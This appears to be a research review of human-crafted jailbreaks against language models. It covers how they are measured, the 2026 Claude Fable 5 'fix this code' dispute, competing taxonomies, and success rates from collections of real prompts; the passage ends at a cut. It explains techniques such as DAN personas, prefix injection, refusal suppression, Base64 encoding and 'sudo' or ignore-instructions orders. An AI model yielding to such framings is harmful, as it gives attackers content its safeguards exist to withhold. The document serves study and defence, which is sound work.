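# Human-crafted jailbreak techniques against language models: the families and the evidence

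## What counts as a human-crafted jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. It is human-crafted if a person, rather than an optimization algorithm or an attacking model, devised the wording or the strategy. People have written jailbreaks by hand since soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. One of the best known, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), tries to get ChatGPT to ignore its safety rules (Kumari, *Explained*, 2026).

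In a harmless example, a company gives its assistant a password and tells it to keep the password secret. The assistant refuses when a user asks for the password directly. If another user gets the password by asking for a poem in which the first letters of the lines spell it, that user has jailbroken the assistant.

### How a chat model receives a conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text and writes what comes next. Markers divide the text into turns. The system turn comes first and holds instructions from whoever runs the service, such as the order to keep the password secret. User turns hold what the person types, and assistant turns hold the model's earlier replies. With each new message, the software sends the whole text again, and the model writes the next assistant turn one word or part of a word at a time. Some services also let the caller write the first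 words of that turn, called a *prefill*, and the model continues from there.

The operator's rule and the user's message reach the model through the same channel. Developers train models to give the system turn priority, but that priority is a learned tendency, and the password sits in the same text as the user's attempts to get it.

*Refusal training* produces another tendency of this sort. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a dangerous request about as readily as a harmless one, so its developer trains it further, with examples and rewards, to decline certain kinds of request. This training can fail because following instructions conflicts with refusing (*competing objectives*), or because the model understands a kind of input that the training never covered (*mismatched generalization*).

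Most large providers now use other defenses besides refusal training. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it runs and block the model's response when they detect a harmful request or output. According to Kumari, OpenAI is developing classifiers that read a model's internal signals while it writes and can interrupt the answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists monitoring as a further layer. The word *safeguards* covers refusal training, input and output filters, and monitoring. A prompt that gets past refusal training may still fail because a filter blocks the answer, so testing a model without the other safeguards measures something different from testing a deployed product.

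### The terms of measurement

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, for which an attack gets a harmful answer under a stated scoring rule. The choice of denominator can change the rate greatly. If a tester tries ten requests ten times each and every request succeeds exactly once, the rate is 100% by request and 10% by attempt.

*Baseline compliance* is the share of the same requests that the model answers when someone asks plainly. Without it, we can't tell how much of the success rate is due to the jailbreak.

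Some jailbreaks are *templates*, fixed texts into which a user can insert different requests. A *universal jailbreak* is one template or strategy that works on most requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes jailbreaks that work consistently across a wide variety of harmful queries. FAR.AI, the safety research organisation that Gleave heads, counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). Anthropic says only that such a prompt unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. Counts of universal jailbreaks from different organisations therefore can't be compared without checking the threshold each one used.

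A jailbreak *transfers* when it works on a model other than the one it was written for. A *composite* jailbreak uses two or more techniques at once. A *static* attack is fixed in advance, while an *adaptive* one changes in response to the model's replies, as when a person reads a refusal and tries a different approach.

### Borders with other attacks

In prompt injection, the hostile text is in material that the model reads on someone's behalf. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI security, describes the indirect form as malicious instructions embedded in external content. For example, the assistant with the password might summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to send the password to a stranger. The user typed nothing wrong and may be the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. Both attacks can use the same wording, since an injected instruction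 may also need to get round a refusal. The defences differ because a system can in principle treat a web page as data and ignore its commands, but it has to take commands from its user.

Fine-tuning away refusals differs from jailbreaking because it changes the model, whereas a jailbreak works only through what the model reads. Someone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can train it a little more until it stops refusing, or edit out the part of its internal activity that goes with refusal. The new model then answers plain requests that the original would refuse. Techzine, a technology news site, notes that such "abliterated" open models run on a user's own hardware with virtually no safeguards.

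Attacks found by optimization work through the input. A program changes the text piece by piece, keeps each change that makes a compliant answer more likely, and often produces a string of characters that no person would write.

Many jailbreaks fall between handwritten and algorithmic, because people now devise a strategy and have a model write the variants, or collect known techniques and have software combine them. FAR.AI took the second approach. Its staff assembled a taxonomy of more than 60 publicly documented techniques, then ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert-guided attacks found 385 and 231, about six times as many on Grok and about thirteen times as many on Gemini, with half as many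 attempts. Neither method found any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert-guided attacks count as human-crafted here because a person chose the strategy, even if a model wrote the final wording. The random ones are a mixed case, because people invented the techniques but software combined them at random.

### Requests the model would have answered, and answers of no use

Suppose a tester wraps 100 requests in an elaborate story and the model answers 50. If it would have answered 30 of those 50 when asked plainly, only the other 20 count as jailbreaks. No safeguard blocked the 30 to begin with, though they may well show that the safeguards are too weak.

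MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, makes this comparison in its jailbreak test. It calls the loss of performance under attack the "Resilience Gap", and none of the 39 models it tested had a jailbreak score equal to its ordinary safety rating. Because the gap measures only the effect of the attacks, it does not show how safe a model was without them.

A second difficulty is that an answer can appear to comply without giving the attacker what they asked for. For example, the assistant might announce the password but give a wrong one. A scoring rule that checks only for refusals would count this as a success. Under the definition above it is a failure, which checking the password would reveal, because the safeguard existed to protect the password and the real one is still secret. Researchers call the loss of accuracy or usefulness in jailbroken answers the *jailbreak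 tax*. Answers to harmful requests are harder to check, because someone with expert knowledge has to judge whether they would help.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The hardest case to classify is an honest rewording of a request that can serve defence or attack, and in June 2026 it became a practical problem. On 9 June, Anthropic released two models that shared one underlying system. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. It released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards it called the strongest it had applied. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both models, barring access by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

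The cause was a report by Amazon researchers. By Anthropic's account, they had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The prompt was reportedly "fix this code". According to Techzine, Amazon had simply rephrased a security-testing exercise as a repair job.

Amazon's report thus treated the rewording as a bypass of the safeguards. The government's actions show its position most clearly. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026), officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department issued its directive, the first use of such powers to restrict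 an AI model. Anthropic's timeline mentions only Amazon and omits the demand for an immediate fix.

Anthropic disputed the importance of the finding. According to CNAS, which called the severity contested, Anthropic had described the technique as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic later published tests showing that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

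Anthropic's follow-up post on its safeguards casts some doubt on that conclusion. In it, the company lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use" and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It therefore seems that the classifiers should have caught code that demonstrates an exploit, even if many other models can write it. The comparison with weaker models is the better argument, but it comes from the company whose product was in question. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted to knowing very little about the specifics.

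Whether getting past a safeguard counts as a jailbreak depends largely on the gap between what the safeguard blocks and what it is meant to prevent. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A prompt that gets only into this margin bypasses the classifier without unlocking the harm it is meant to prevent. Anthropic still calls that a jailbreak, but a "minor" one, and distinguishes it from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unblocks some specific dangerous behaviour, and from a universal one.

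This usage is sensible. The definition doesn't mention deceit, and it couldn't, because a programmer who wants a bug fixed and an intruder looking for a way in can type the same three words. Whether something is a jailbreak and whether it matters are separate questions, but in June people treated an answer to the first as an answer to the second.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that many security practitioners had complained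 about harmless requests being flagged.

### Two severity scales

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to rate flaws in ordinary software. Jailbreaks had no equivalent, and Anthropic concluded that developers had no agreed way to decide which findings to fix first and governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. In July 2026 it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Techzine noted that OpenAI was absent.

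In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to the June testimony of its executive director, Meserole (2026). Both scales rate only cyber jailbreaks, on nearly the same four dimensions. The table's entries for the Forum's framework are based on Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

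| Dimension | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (both scales) | Nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | Anthropic: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts. Forum: attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards |
| Breadth (Anthropic) or capability scope (Forum) | One vulnerability, or one action or target | Forum: at least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
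| Ease of weaponization (Anthropic) or of deployment (Forum) | Forum: a highly skilled person must steer the model | Forum: a novice gets an automated attack with little effort |
| Discoverability (Anthropic) or ease of discovery (Forum) | Anthropic: months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter. Forum: great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Already public |

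Anthropic adds the four scores to place a jailbreak in a band from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each band several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The Forum scores each dimension from zero to three and groups the first two as severity and the last two as likelihood. Capability gain again has the most influence, setting both a floor and a ceiling for the rest, although Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum warns a zero does not make a jailbreak harmless.

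If Anthropic's tests of the June finding are right, weaker models could do everything that the reworded prompt got Fable 5 to do, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0. If just one of the vulnerabilities had been beyond every other available model, the finding would have scored higher. Breadth would score above zero because the method turned up several flaws, and discoverability would get the top score because the press printed the prompt. Ease of weaponization is harder to score, since the prompt took no skill but a list of flaws is not yet an attack. The rating therefore depends on who runs the comparison with other models and how well they do it.

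The point of comparison also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then would have received a high rating, assuming no other tool could find it. A model that finds it today receives a zero, because every scanner detects it. This is a reasonable way to measure added risk, but it oddly means that weak safeguards at one company lower the rated severity of a jailbreak at another, since the attacker could have used the first company's model.

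0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses an older kind of score, which measures how far a technique reaches but not what an attacker gains by it. The formula has a maximum of 10 and gives a technique points for each additional vendor and model it affects, the range of subjects it can be used for, and the fidelity of the output. A technique that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95.

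A published scale also doesn't settle who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft, but they object that developers grade reports about their own models, often with rubrics outsiders can't read, and that low grades benefit the developers' reputations. They want an independent body to do the grading, and they want similar scales for other catastrophic risks. The Forum's framework is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

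## The principles by which techniques are classified

Researchers have proposed many taxonomies of jailbreaks that sort the same prompts by different principles. Some group techniques by the model weakness they exploit, and others by the level of language the attacker changes, by how the attacker produces the prompt, or by features a tester can check by reading the prompt. Other researchers start with collections of real prompts and sort the techniques they find there.

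### Sorting by the failure exploited

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two failures of refusal training.

*Competing objectives* arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a user can write a prompt that makes the first two conflict with the third. In prefix injection, for example, the user asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, harmless-looking phrase. The model writes the phrase because training has penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. It then goes on to answer because refusals rarely follow such an agreeable opening in its training text. In refusal suppression, the user bans the words that refusals normally contain.

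Wei and colleagues tried prefix injection and refusal suppression on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 answered 3% of them when asked plainly. Prefix injection got answers to 22%, but only 6% when a plain greeting replaced the prefix. Refusal suppression got answers to 25%, and to none when the team reversed the rules. The specific wording therefore seems to matter, although the first comparison is only about seven successes against two.

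*Mismatched generalization* occurs when a model has a skill that its refusal training didn't cover. This can happen because pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, but its developers had probably never trained it to refuse requests written that way. When Wei and colleagues encoded the request and asked for an encoded answer, GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests. It complied with 9% when they encoded only the request and 6% when they asked only for an encoded answer. They also classify ciphers, translation and unusual output formats as cases of mismatched generalization.

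The benefit of encoding the answer shows that the two failures overlap. The researchers took this benefit as a sign that the words a model has already written affect whether it refuses, which is also how prefix injection works. They could confirm their explanations only indirectly because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data private.

### The argument about scale

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not remove either failure. They blamed competing objectives on what training rewards. Their example was the objective for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, which has roughly this form:

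score = reward for preferred answers − penalty for moving away from the base model + credit for predicting ordinary text

The first term of the training objective rewards refusals, while the other two favour behaviour the model learned earlier. Training a larger model on the same objective involves the same trade-off.

Scale can make mismatched generalization worse, because refusal training has to cover each new skill a model gains. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to interpret the Base64 requests, and 91% of its replies were too unclear to score. GPT-4 could interpret the requests, so it could also answer them.

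The argument about competing objectives is weaker than the one about mismatched generalization, because it shows that a trade-off exists but not which objective will prevail. A developer can train a model strongly towards refusal if it accepts the drawbacks. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role-play, even refused a harmless request placed in a role-play template. The argument about mismatched generalization holds as long as developers add skills faster than they extend refusal training.

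These models are no longer current, but later progress does not refute a claim about scale *alone*. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 in 2026, but Anthropic had also protected that model with classifiers. Wei and colleagues had called for safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that can't read Base64 will miss a request written in it.

### Whether two failures are enough

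The pair is still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes mismatched generalization to the small amount of safety data, which leads a model to overfit to the attack patterns it saw in training. Two other groups think the pair is incomplete.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) redefines the failures by regions of training data. Competing objectives covers answers that are both helpful and harmful, and mismatched generalization covers pretraining material that the safety data doesn't cover. A third category, lack of robustness, applies when the safety data includes a kind of harmful request but has too few examples of it, so that a small change in wording can get the model to answer. A fourth, mixed attacks, covers combinations of the others. Adding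 lack of robustness is reasonable, but the category is hard to apply because the difference between no examples and too few is one of degree, and outsiders can't inspect the data to find out which it was.

Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, make the more serious objection, which is that some weaknesses come from the way a model runs. They describe two:

- Attention dilution: a model has limited attention to spread over its input, so a long or cluttered prompt leaves less for the harmful part.
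- Prefix dependency: a model writes each word in the light of the words before it, with no built-in step for looking back and reconsidering.

They add two weaknesses from training. The first is unfamiliar input, which is close to mismatched generalization. The second is "implicit patterns", which are human habits the model has picked up, such as deferring to authority.

Prefix dependency fits easily under competing objectives, since prefix injection relies on it. Attention dilution fits less well. Wei and colleagues had classified "distractors", long runs of unrelated requests, under mismatched generalization, which suggests that more refusal training on such prompts should help. If Zhou and colleagues are right, it would be better to split the input and check each part separately.

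### Sorting by language, production or mechanism

Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, thought that existing classifications were ad hoc and borrowed a structure from linguistics. They used five levels:

- orthographic: the attacker changes the script, spelling or encoding
- lexical: the attack depends on particular words or strings
- morpho-syntactic: the attack uses sentence structure, for example an unfinished sentence that the model completes
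- semantic: the literal meaning does most of the work, as in a direct order to ignore earlier instructions
- pragmatic: the attack depends on context, as in role-play, pleading or disguising one task as another

Rao and colleagues classify the attacker's intent separately from the technique, because one technique can serve many ends. In Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of an AI character, the intent is always to leak information, whatever technique the player uses. The linguistic levels by which Rao and colleagues classify techniques can overlap. When they sorted the attacks from *Jailbroken*, they listed the one that used poems as both orthographic and pragmatic.

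To compare 17 attacks under equal conditions, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into six categories by whether an attack changes the original question and, if so, how the attacker produces the new text. Human-based attacks are prompts that people have posted online, and obfuscation-based attacks encode, translate or break up the question. Heuristic-based attacks mutate existing prompts by automated search, feedback-based attacks revise a prompt using scores or signals from the model, and fine-tuning-based attacks train another model to write attacks. Parameter-based attacks leave the question unchanged and alter the model's text-generation settings. The paper also records whether each attack needs access to the model's internals and whether it starts from an existing jailbreak.

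The last detail proved useful in tests on models from 2023 and 2024. Even lightweight defences completely blocked heuristic-based attacks, which started from human-written prompts and produced variants with similar patterns. But the scheme offers little for human-crafted techniques, because most of them fall into the first two categories and the label "human-based" identifies where a prompt came from rather than why it works.

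Two later papers are systematizations of knowledge (SoK), a genre of security research. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort attacks into seven types and place any attack that could fit several by its "dominant mechanism". Strategy-based attacks, such as DAN, use human rhetoric or framing. Flaw-based attacks exploit a model's weaknesses, such as poor handling of ciphers or some languages. The other five types are multi-round, template-based, shuffle-based (reordering or spacing out the text), LLM-based (written by another model) and logprob-based (guided by internal signals). This list mixes principles, since "LLM-based" describes the source of a prompt and "multi-round" describes the number of turns. One attack could easily fit several types, such as a persuasive multi-round attack that a model writes to exploit a flaw.

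*SoK* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) first divides attacks by whether the attacker can see inside the model. It then breaks each attack into small tactics that can occur together, rather than assigning it to one exclusive category. It has separate taxonomies for defences and for weaknesses in models.

### The MLCommons method

MLCommons needed categories for a test that different organisations could repeat. If the mix of attacks changes between two rounds of testing, a better score may only mean that the second round was easier. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, set six requirements for a taxonomy that would prevent this:

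1. It covers only manipulation of a single prompt.
2. Its top level divides attacks by mechanism and not by the harm they cause.
3. Each prompt belongs to exactly one of the lowest categories.
4. Each division follows one stated rule.
5. Each category contains prompts that a tester can run.
6. The categories span the major families of attack.

The team drafted a hierarchy, tried to place documented attacks in it, and revised it whenever an attack fitted two places or none. They planned to stop when every attack fitted exactly one place and another round produced no changes. The resulting hierarchy has four families. Perturbation changes the surface form of a request through misspellings or synonyms, and Encoding Abuse hides the request in a code or a rigid format. Overt Carriers are open attempts in ordinary language, such as personas and orders to ignore the rules. Composition & Ordering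 arranges the parts of a prompt to get around the safeguards, such as by placing a harmful request after a harmless scene. MLCommons published the method without benchmark results.

### One prompt under eight schemes

Suppose a user wants the password from the assistant described earlier. In one message, the user tells the assistant to play a talkative castle steward, describes a scene at the castle gate, and writes the request for the password in a simple code. The schemes would classify the message as follows.

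| Scheme | Classification |
|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Competing objectives for the persona, mismatched generalization for the code; the scene could go under either |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Mixed attack |
| Zhou and colleagues | Implicit pattern and unfamiliar input, plus attention dilution if the scene is long |
| Rao and colleagues | Pragmatic for the persona and scene, orthographic for the code |
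| Chu and colleagues | Probably obfuscation-based, where they put a similar combination |
| Xu and colleagues | Strategy-based or flaw-based, depending on which mechanism dominates |
| Hong and colleagues | An attack from outside the model, with each tactic recorded |
| Maple and colleagues | Overt Carriers, Encoding Abuse or Composition & Ordering if one clearly dominates; otherwise out of scope |

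The main disagreement is over whether a prompt may have several labels. If only one is allowed, whoever classifies the prompt has to decide which part dominates, and this may not be clear from reading it. For a prompt that combines a persona with code, a tester could remove each part in turn and see whether the prompt still works. But the persona might work on one model and the code on another, so the same prompt would be strategy-based on the first and flaw-based on the second.

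Published classifications sometimes put the same technique in different categories. Chu and colleagues classify DrAttack, a method that breaks a request into innocent-looking pieces, as obfuscation, while Xu and colleagues classify it as strategy.

### What a good taxonomy must do

A taxonomy should cover the known cases, lead independent annotators to the same classification, have categories that do not overlap, and predict which defence or change to a model will affect which technique, but none of these schemes does all four.

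The main weakness of the MLCommons method is its coverage. It leaves out multi-turn conversations, attacks in other languages, and composite prompts with no dominant mechanism. Omitting other languages is inconsistent with the explanation of its sixth requirement, which lists translation among the families a taxonomy should span. Xu and colleagues include multi-turn conversations and other languages but exclude prefills.

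The MLCommons method is the best at keeping categories apart, and its written rules should also help annotators agree. But they may disagree when separating misspellings and rewordings made by hand for one prompt from those designed for reuse, because annotators who see only the finished prompt often can't tell which it is.

Published figures don't show how well annotators agree when they classify attacks. Chu and colleagues report an agreement coefficient of 0.87, where 1 is perfect, but it measures whether three people agreed that an answer was harmful, not whether they classified the attack the same way. All three members of Zhou's team labelled every attack independently and then resolved their differences by discussion. This is good practice, but the final labels don't show how often they disagreed at first. Most of the 43 entries in their table have more than one of the four weaknesses,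 which also shows how hard it is to separate failures.

Schemes based on failures should be the best at prediction. Zhou and colleagues match each weakness to defences, pairing unfamiliar input with training on more languages, for example, and prefix dependency with checks during generation. But they derive these matches from their definitions. The results in *Jailbroken* suggest that two failures are too few for prediction. Claude v1.3 refused all 32 requests under AIM, a popular role-play template, but answered 16% under refusal suppression and 25% when the user banned long words. All three attacks exploit competing objectives, so Anthropic could not have used that label to predict which of them its training would stop.

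### Six families

The most workable approach is to label techniques instead of whole prompts, by what the attacker visibly changes, and to separate them where different defences seem likely to work. The MLCommons families provide a start. Conversations, other languages and prefills then have to go back in, and the weaknesses that Zhou and colleagues identified justify treating length and the start of the answer separately. This gives six families of human-crafted technique:

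- Role-play, claimed authority and persuasion change who seems to be speaking or the reason for helping.
- Fiction, hypotheticals and changes of style leave the request readable but present it as a story, a supposition or a poem.
- Encodings, ciphers and low-resource languages (those with little training text) put the request in a form that refusal training may not have covered. Deliberate misspellings belong here too.
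- Escalation over several turns spreads the request across a conversation.
- Many-shot and long-context attacks put a large number of examples, or a great deal of other text, before the request.
- Prefilled answers and forced output formats control how the answer begins or what it may contain. Prefix injection and refusal suppression belong here.

The castle steward prompt uses techniques from the first three families and gets all three labels.

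Role-play and fiction are the hardest families to separate, because a persona usually comes with a story. A poem changes the style of a request, but like a cipher, it may work because refusal training included few examples of it. A long escalation also fills the model's context, and a demand for an answer in code is both a forced format and an encoding. The request to "fix this code" that led to the dispute over Claude Fable 5 doesn't fit any family well. It is closest to the first, because it gives a reason for helping, but that reason may be true.

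## What collections of real jailbreak prompts show

Most of the schemes in the previous section are based on an idea about why jailbreaks work. Other researchers instead collect prompts that people have written, set aside the ordinary ones and sort the rest. These collections show which techniques people use and how often, but they are a much poorer guide to which techniques work.

### Gathering prompts and telling them apart

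*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early collection of 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website where people posted jailbreaks for ChatGPT. The collection includes only prompts written to get round ChatGPT's safeguards, and they date from February to April 2023.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, searched more widely, using 14 sources that included three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat groups that people join by invitation) and three prompt-sharing websites. They gathered 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 and counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

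The team identified jailbreaks mainly by users' own labels. A prompt generally counted if its poster had tagged it as a jailbreak or posted it in a forum devoted to jailbreaks. This is practical for thousands of prompts, but it misses jailbreaks that nobody tagged and includes tagged prompts that don't work. As a check, three people labelled a sample of 400 prompts. Their agreement coefficient was 0.925, but this measures how well they agreed with one another, not with the tags.

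Separating jailbreaks from ordinary prompts by meaning would also have been hard. When Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts this way, most jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts for games and stories, because both ask ChatGPT to play a character.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, drew 448 prompts from many of the same places and dropped any that users had voted down. Down-votes suggest that a prompt doesn't work, so the filter probably improved the collection. But it also removed many of the failures, so the collection can't show how often people's jailbreaks fail.

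### Coding by hand, clustering by wording

Three members of Liu's team sorted the 78 prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an existing technical report. They compared their answers, merged some categories, added others and sorted the prompts again. They ended with ten patterns in three groups:

- Pretending changes the situation but leaves the question as it is. Its patterns are character role-play, assumed responsibility and research experiments.
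- Attention shifting also changes the task, for example from answering a question to continuing a text. Its patterns are text continuation, logical reasoning, program execution and translation.
- Privilege escalation tries to switch the restrictions off. Its patterns are a superior model, "sudo" mode (named after a command that gives a computer user full control) and a simulated jailbreak.

An attacker using pretending might tell the password assistant from earlier to play a castle steward, then ask it for the password. With attention shifting, the attacker might ask it to finish a story in which the steward says the password. With privilege escalation, the attacker would tell it that it is now in a mode without secrets.

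Yu and colleagues used a similar method and also found ten patterns, but grouped them into five categories: disguised intent, role play, structured response, virtual AI simulation and hybrid strategies. Two coders then applied the finished codebook to the prompts, with an agreement coefficient of 0.873. This figure measures agreement on the classification itself, unlike those published with the schemes in the previous section. It may be slightly high, since the team had written the codebook for these same prompts.

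The rules for categorizing prompts have a large effect on the results. Liu and colleagues allowed several labels per prompt and found pretending in 76 of their 78 prompts (97%). Yu and colleagues gave each prompt one category and put combinations under hybrid strategies. They also separated prompts that ask the model to imitate another AI (218 of the 448) from other role play (141). Role play can therefore appear to account for nearly all jailbreaks or for under a third of them, even though both collections draw on Jailbreak Chat.

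Shen and colleagues grouped jailbreak prompts with software. They scored the similarity of every pair by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs that scored above 0.5, then looked for groups of prompts with many links between them. This produced 131 clusters, which they call communities. Only 11 of them contained nine or more prompts.

This method is good at tracing copies. The small clusters lasted 42 days on average and involved two accounts, while the large ones lasted 208 days and involved 24. The researchers suggest that people share prompts that work and write variants of them, while other prompts soon disappear. But wording is an imperfect guide to a prompt's mechanism. "DAN" is the top distinctive word in four of the 11 large clusters, so the method split one well-known persona across several clusters. It would also put an old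 trick in a new cluster if the wording were completely different.

### Larger collections

Forum posts contain only what people chose to share. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) instead mined tactics from logs of users' conversations with chatbots, partly by hand and partly with GPT-4. The researchers used the results to build WildJailbreak, a dataset for safety training and evaluation. Logs can include attempts that nobody posted, but researchers can study only the services whose logs they can get.

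JailbreakDB is far larger. Hong and colleagues, whose taxonomies came up in the previous section, assembled it from 48 sources while reviewing the research literature. The 2026 version has 445,752 jailbreaks, each a pair of system prompt and user prompt, and 1,094,122 benign prompts from another 14 sources. The team merged, cleaned and expanded the collections, so the jailbreak total is not a count of jailbreaks that people invented. The dataset is more useful for training and testing filters, and the team didn't use it for its own main experiment.

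### Common techniques and effective ones

Liu's team tested each of the 78 prompts with 40 forbidden questions on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, repeating every combination five times. The overall success rates, calculated from the paper's counts, were 87.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.6% for GPT-4. The paper's text gives 87.2% as the GPT-4 figure, apparently by mistake. Both models are now outdated, but the results are still useful for comparing how common a technique is with how well it works.

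GPT-4 answered 29% of the questions when the researchers asked them without a jailbreak prompt, but almost all of those answers were about political campaigning and government decisions, two topics on which it answered every time despite OpenAI's policy. On the other topics, it answered about 5% of questions without a jailbreak prompt and 66% with one, so the prompts had a much larger effect than the overall averages suggest.

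Character role-play was the most common pattern, with a success rate of 87.4%. Simulated jailbreaks and superior models did slightly better, at 93.5% and 93.3%, and the paper calls them the most effective patterns. The numbers of attempts imply that 70 prompts used role-play, ten used a superior model and only two simulated a jailbreak. A six-point lead based on two prompts means very little. Program execution had the lowest rate, 69.0%, also from two prompts. ChatGPT sometimes explained the program instead of answering the forbidden question.

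The prompts in Yu's collection also varied much less in success than in popularity. The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 and counted any reply except a refusal as a success.

| Category | Prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual AI simulation | 218 | 27% |
| Role play | 141 | 24% |
| Structured response | 42 | 20% |
| Hybrid strategies | 37 | 29% |
| Disguised intent | 10 | 21% |

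Virtual AI simulation has almost 22 times as many prompts as disguised intent, but its success rate is only six points higher.

Shen and colleagues made the most direct comparison. On GPT-3.5, 55 prompts from the 11 large clusters succeeded in 68.5% of attempts, and 129 prompts from the smaller clusters succeeded in 64.4%. Sixteen of the 129 succeeded more than 95% of the time, even though few people had copied them. (GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. On political lobbying the jailbreaks actually lowered the rate, from 97% to 90%, partly because badly designed prompts led the model to refuse.)

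If success doesn't explain why some techniques are so common, ease and copying probably do. Liu and colleagues point out that pretending only requires a change of scene, whereas a translation attack takes knowledge of two languages and a "sudo" prompt takes some knowledge of computing. Copying then adds to the count of techniques that are already popular. Yu's team kept every version of prompts such as DAN, so its 218 virtual AI prompts contain fewer than 218 separate ideas.

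### The Sapienza challenge

A collection of posts doesn't record how often each technique failed. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, avoided this problem by watching people attempt jailbreaks. They recruited 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome and gave each a two-hour session with Minerva-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on Italian and English text. The students worked mostly in Italian and could continue a conversation over several turns.

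In some of the nine tasks, the students had to get the model to produce harmful or biased content, breach privacy or make a false statement. In others, they had to get past an arbitrary restriction, extract a secret word or make the model reveal its system prompt. The researchers labelled 1,364 conversations by hand, and 185 of them (13.6%) succeeded. Most conversations had several labels, so the rows below overlap.

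| Family | What it includes | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Gradual escalation, many examples, false premises | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Role-play, stories, harmless-seeming contexts | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Authority, emotion, urgency, threats | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Distractors, splitting the request, very long prompts | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
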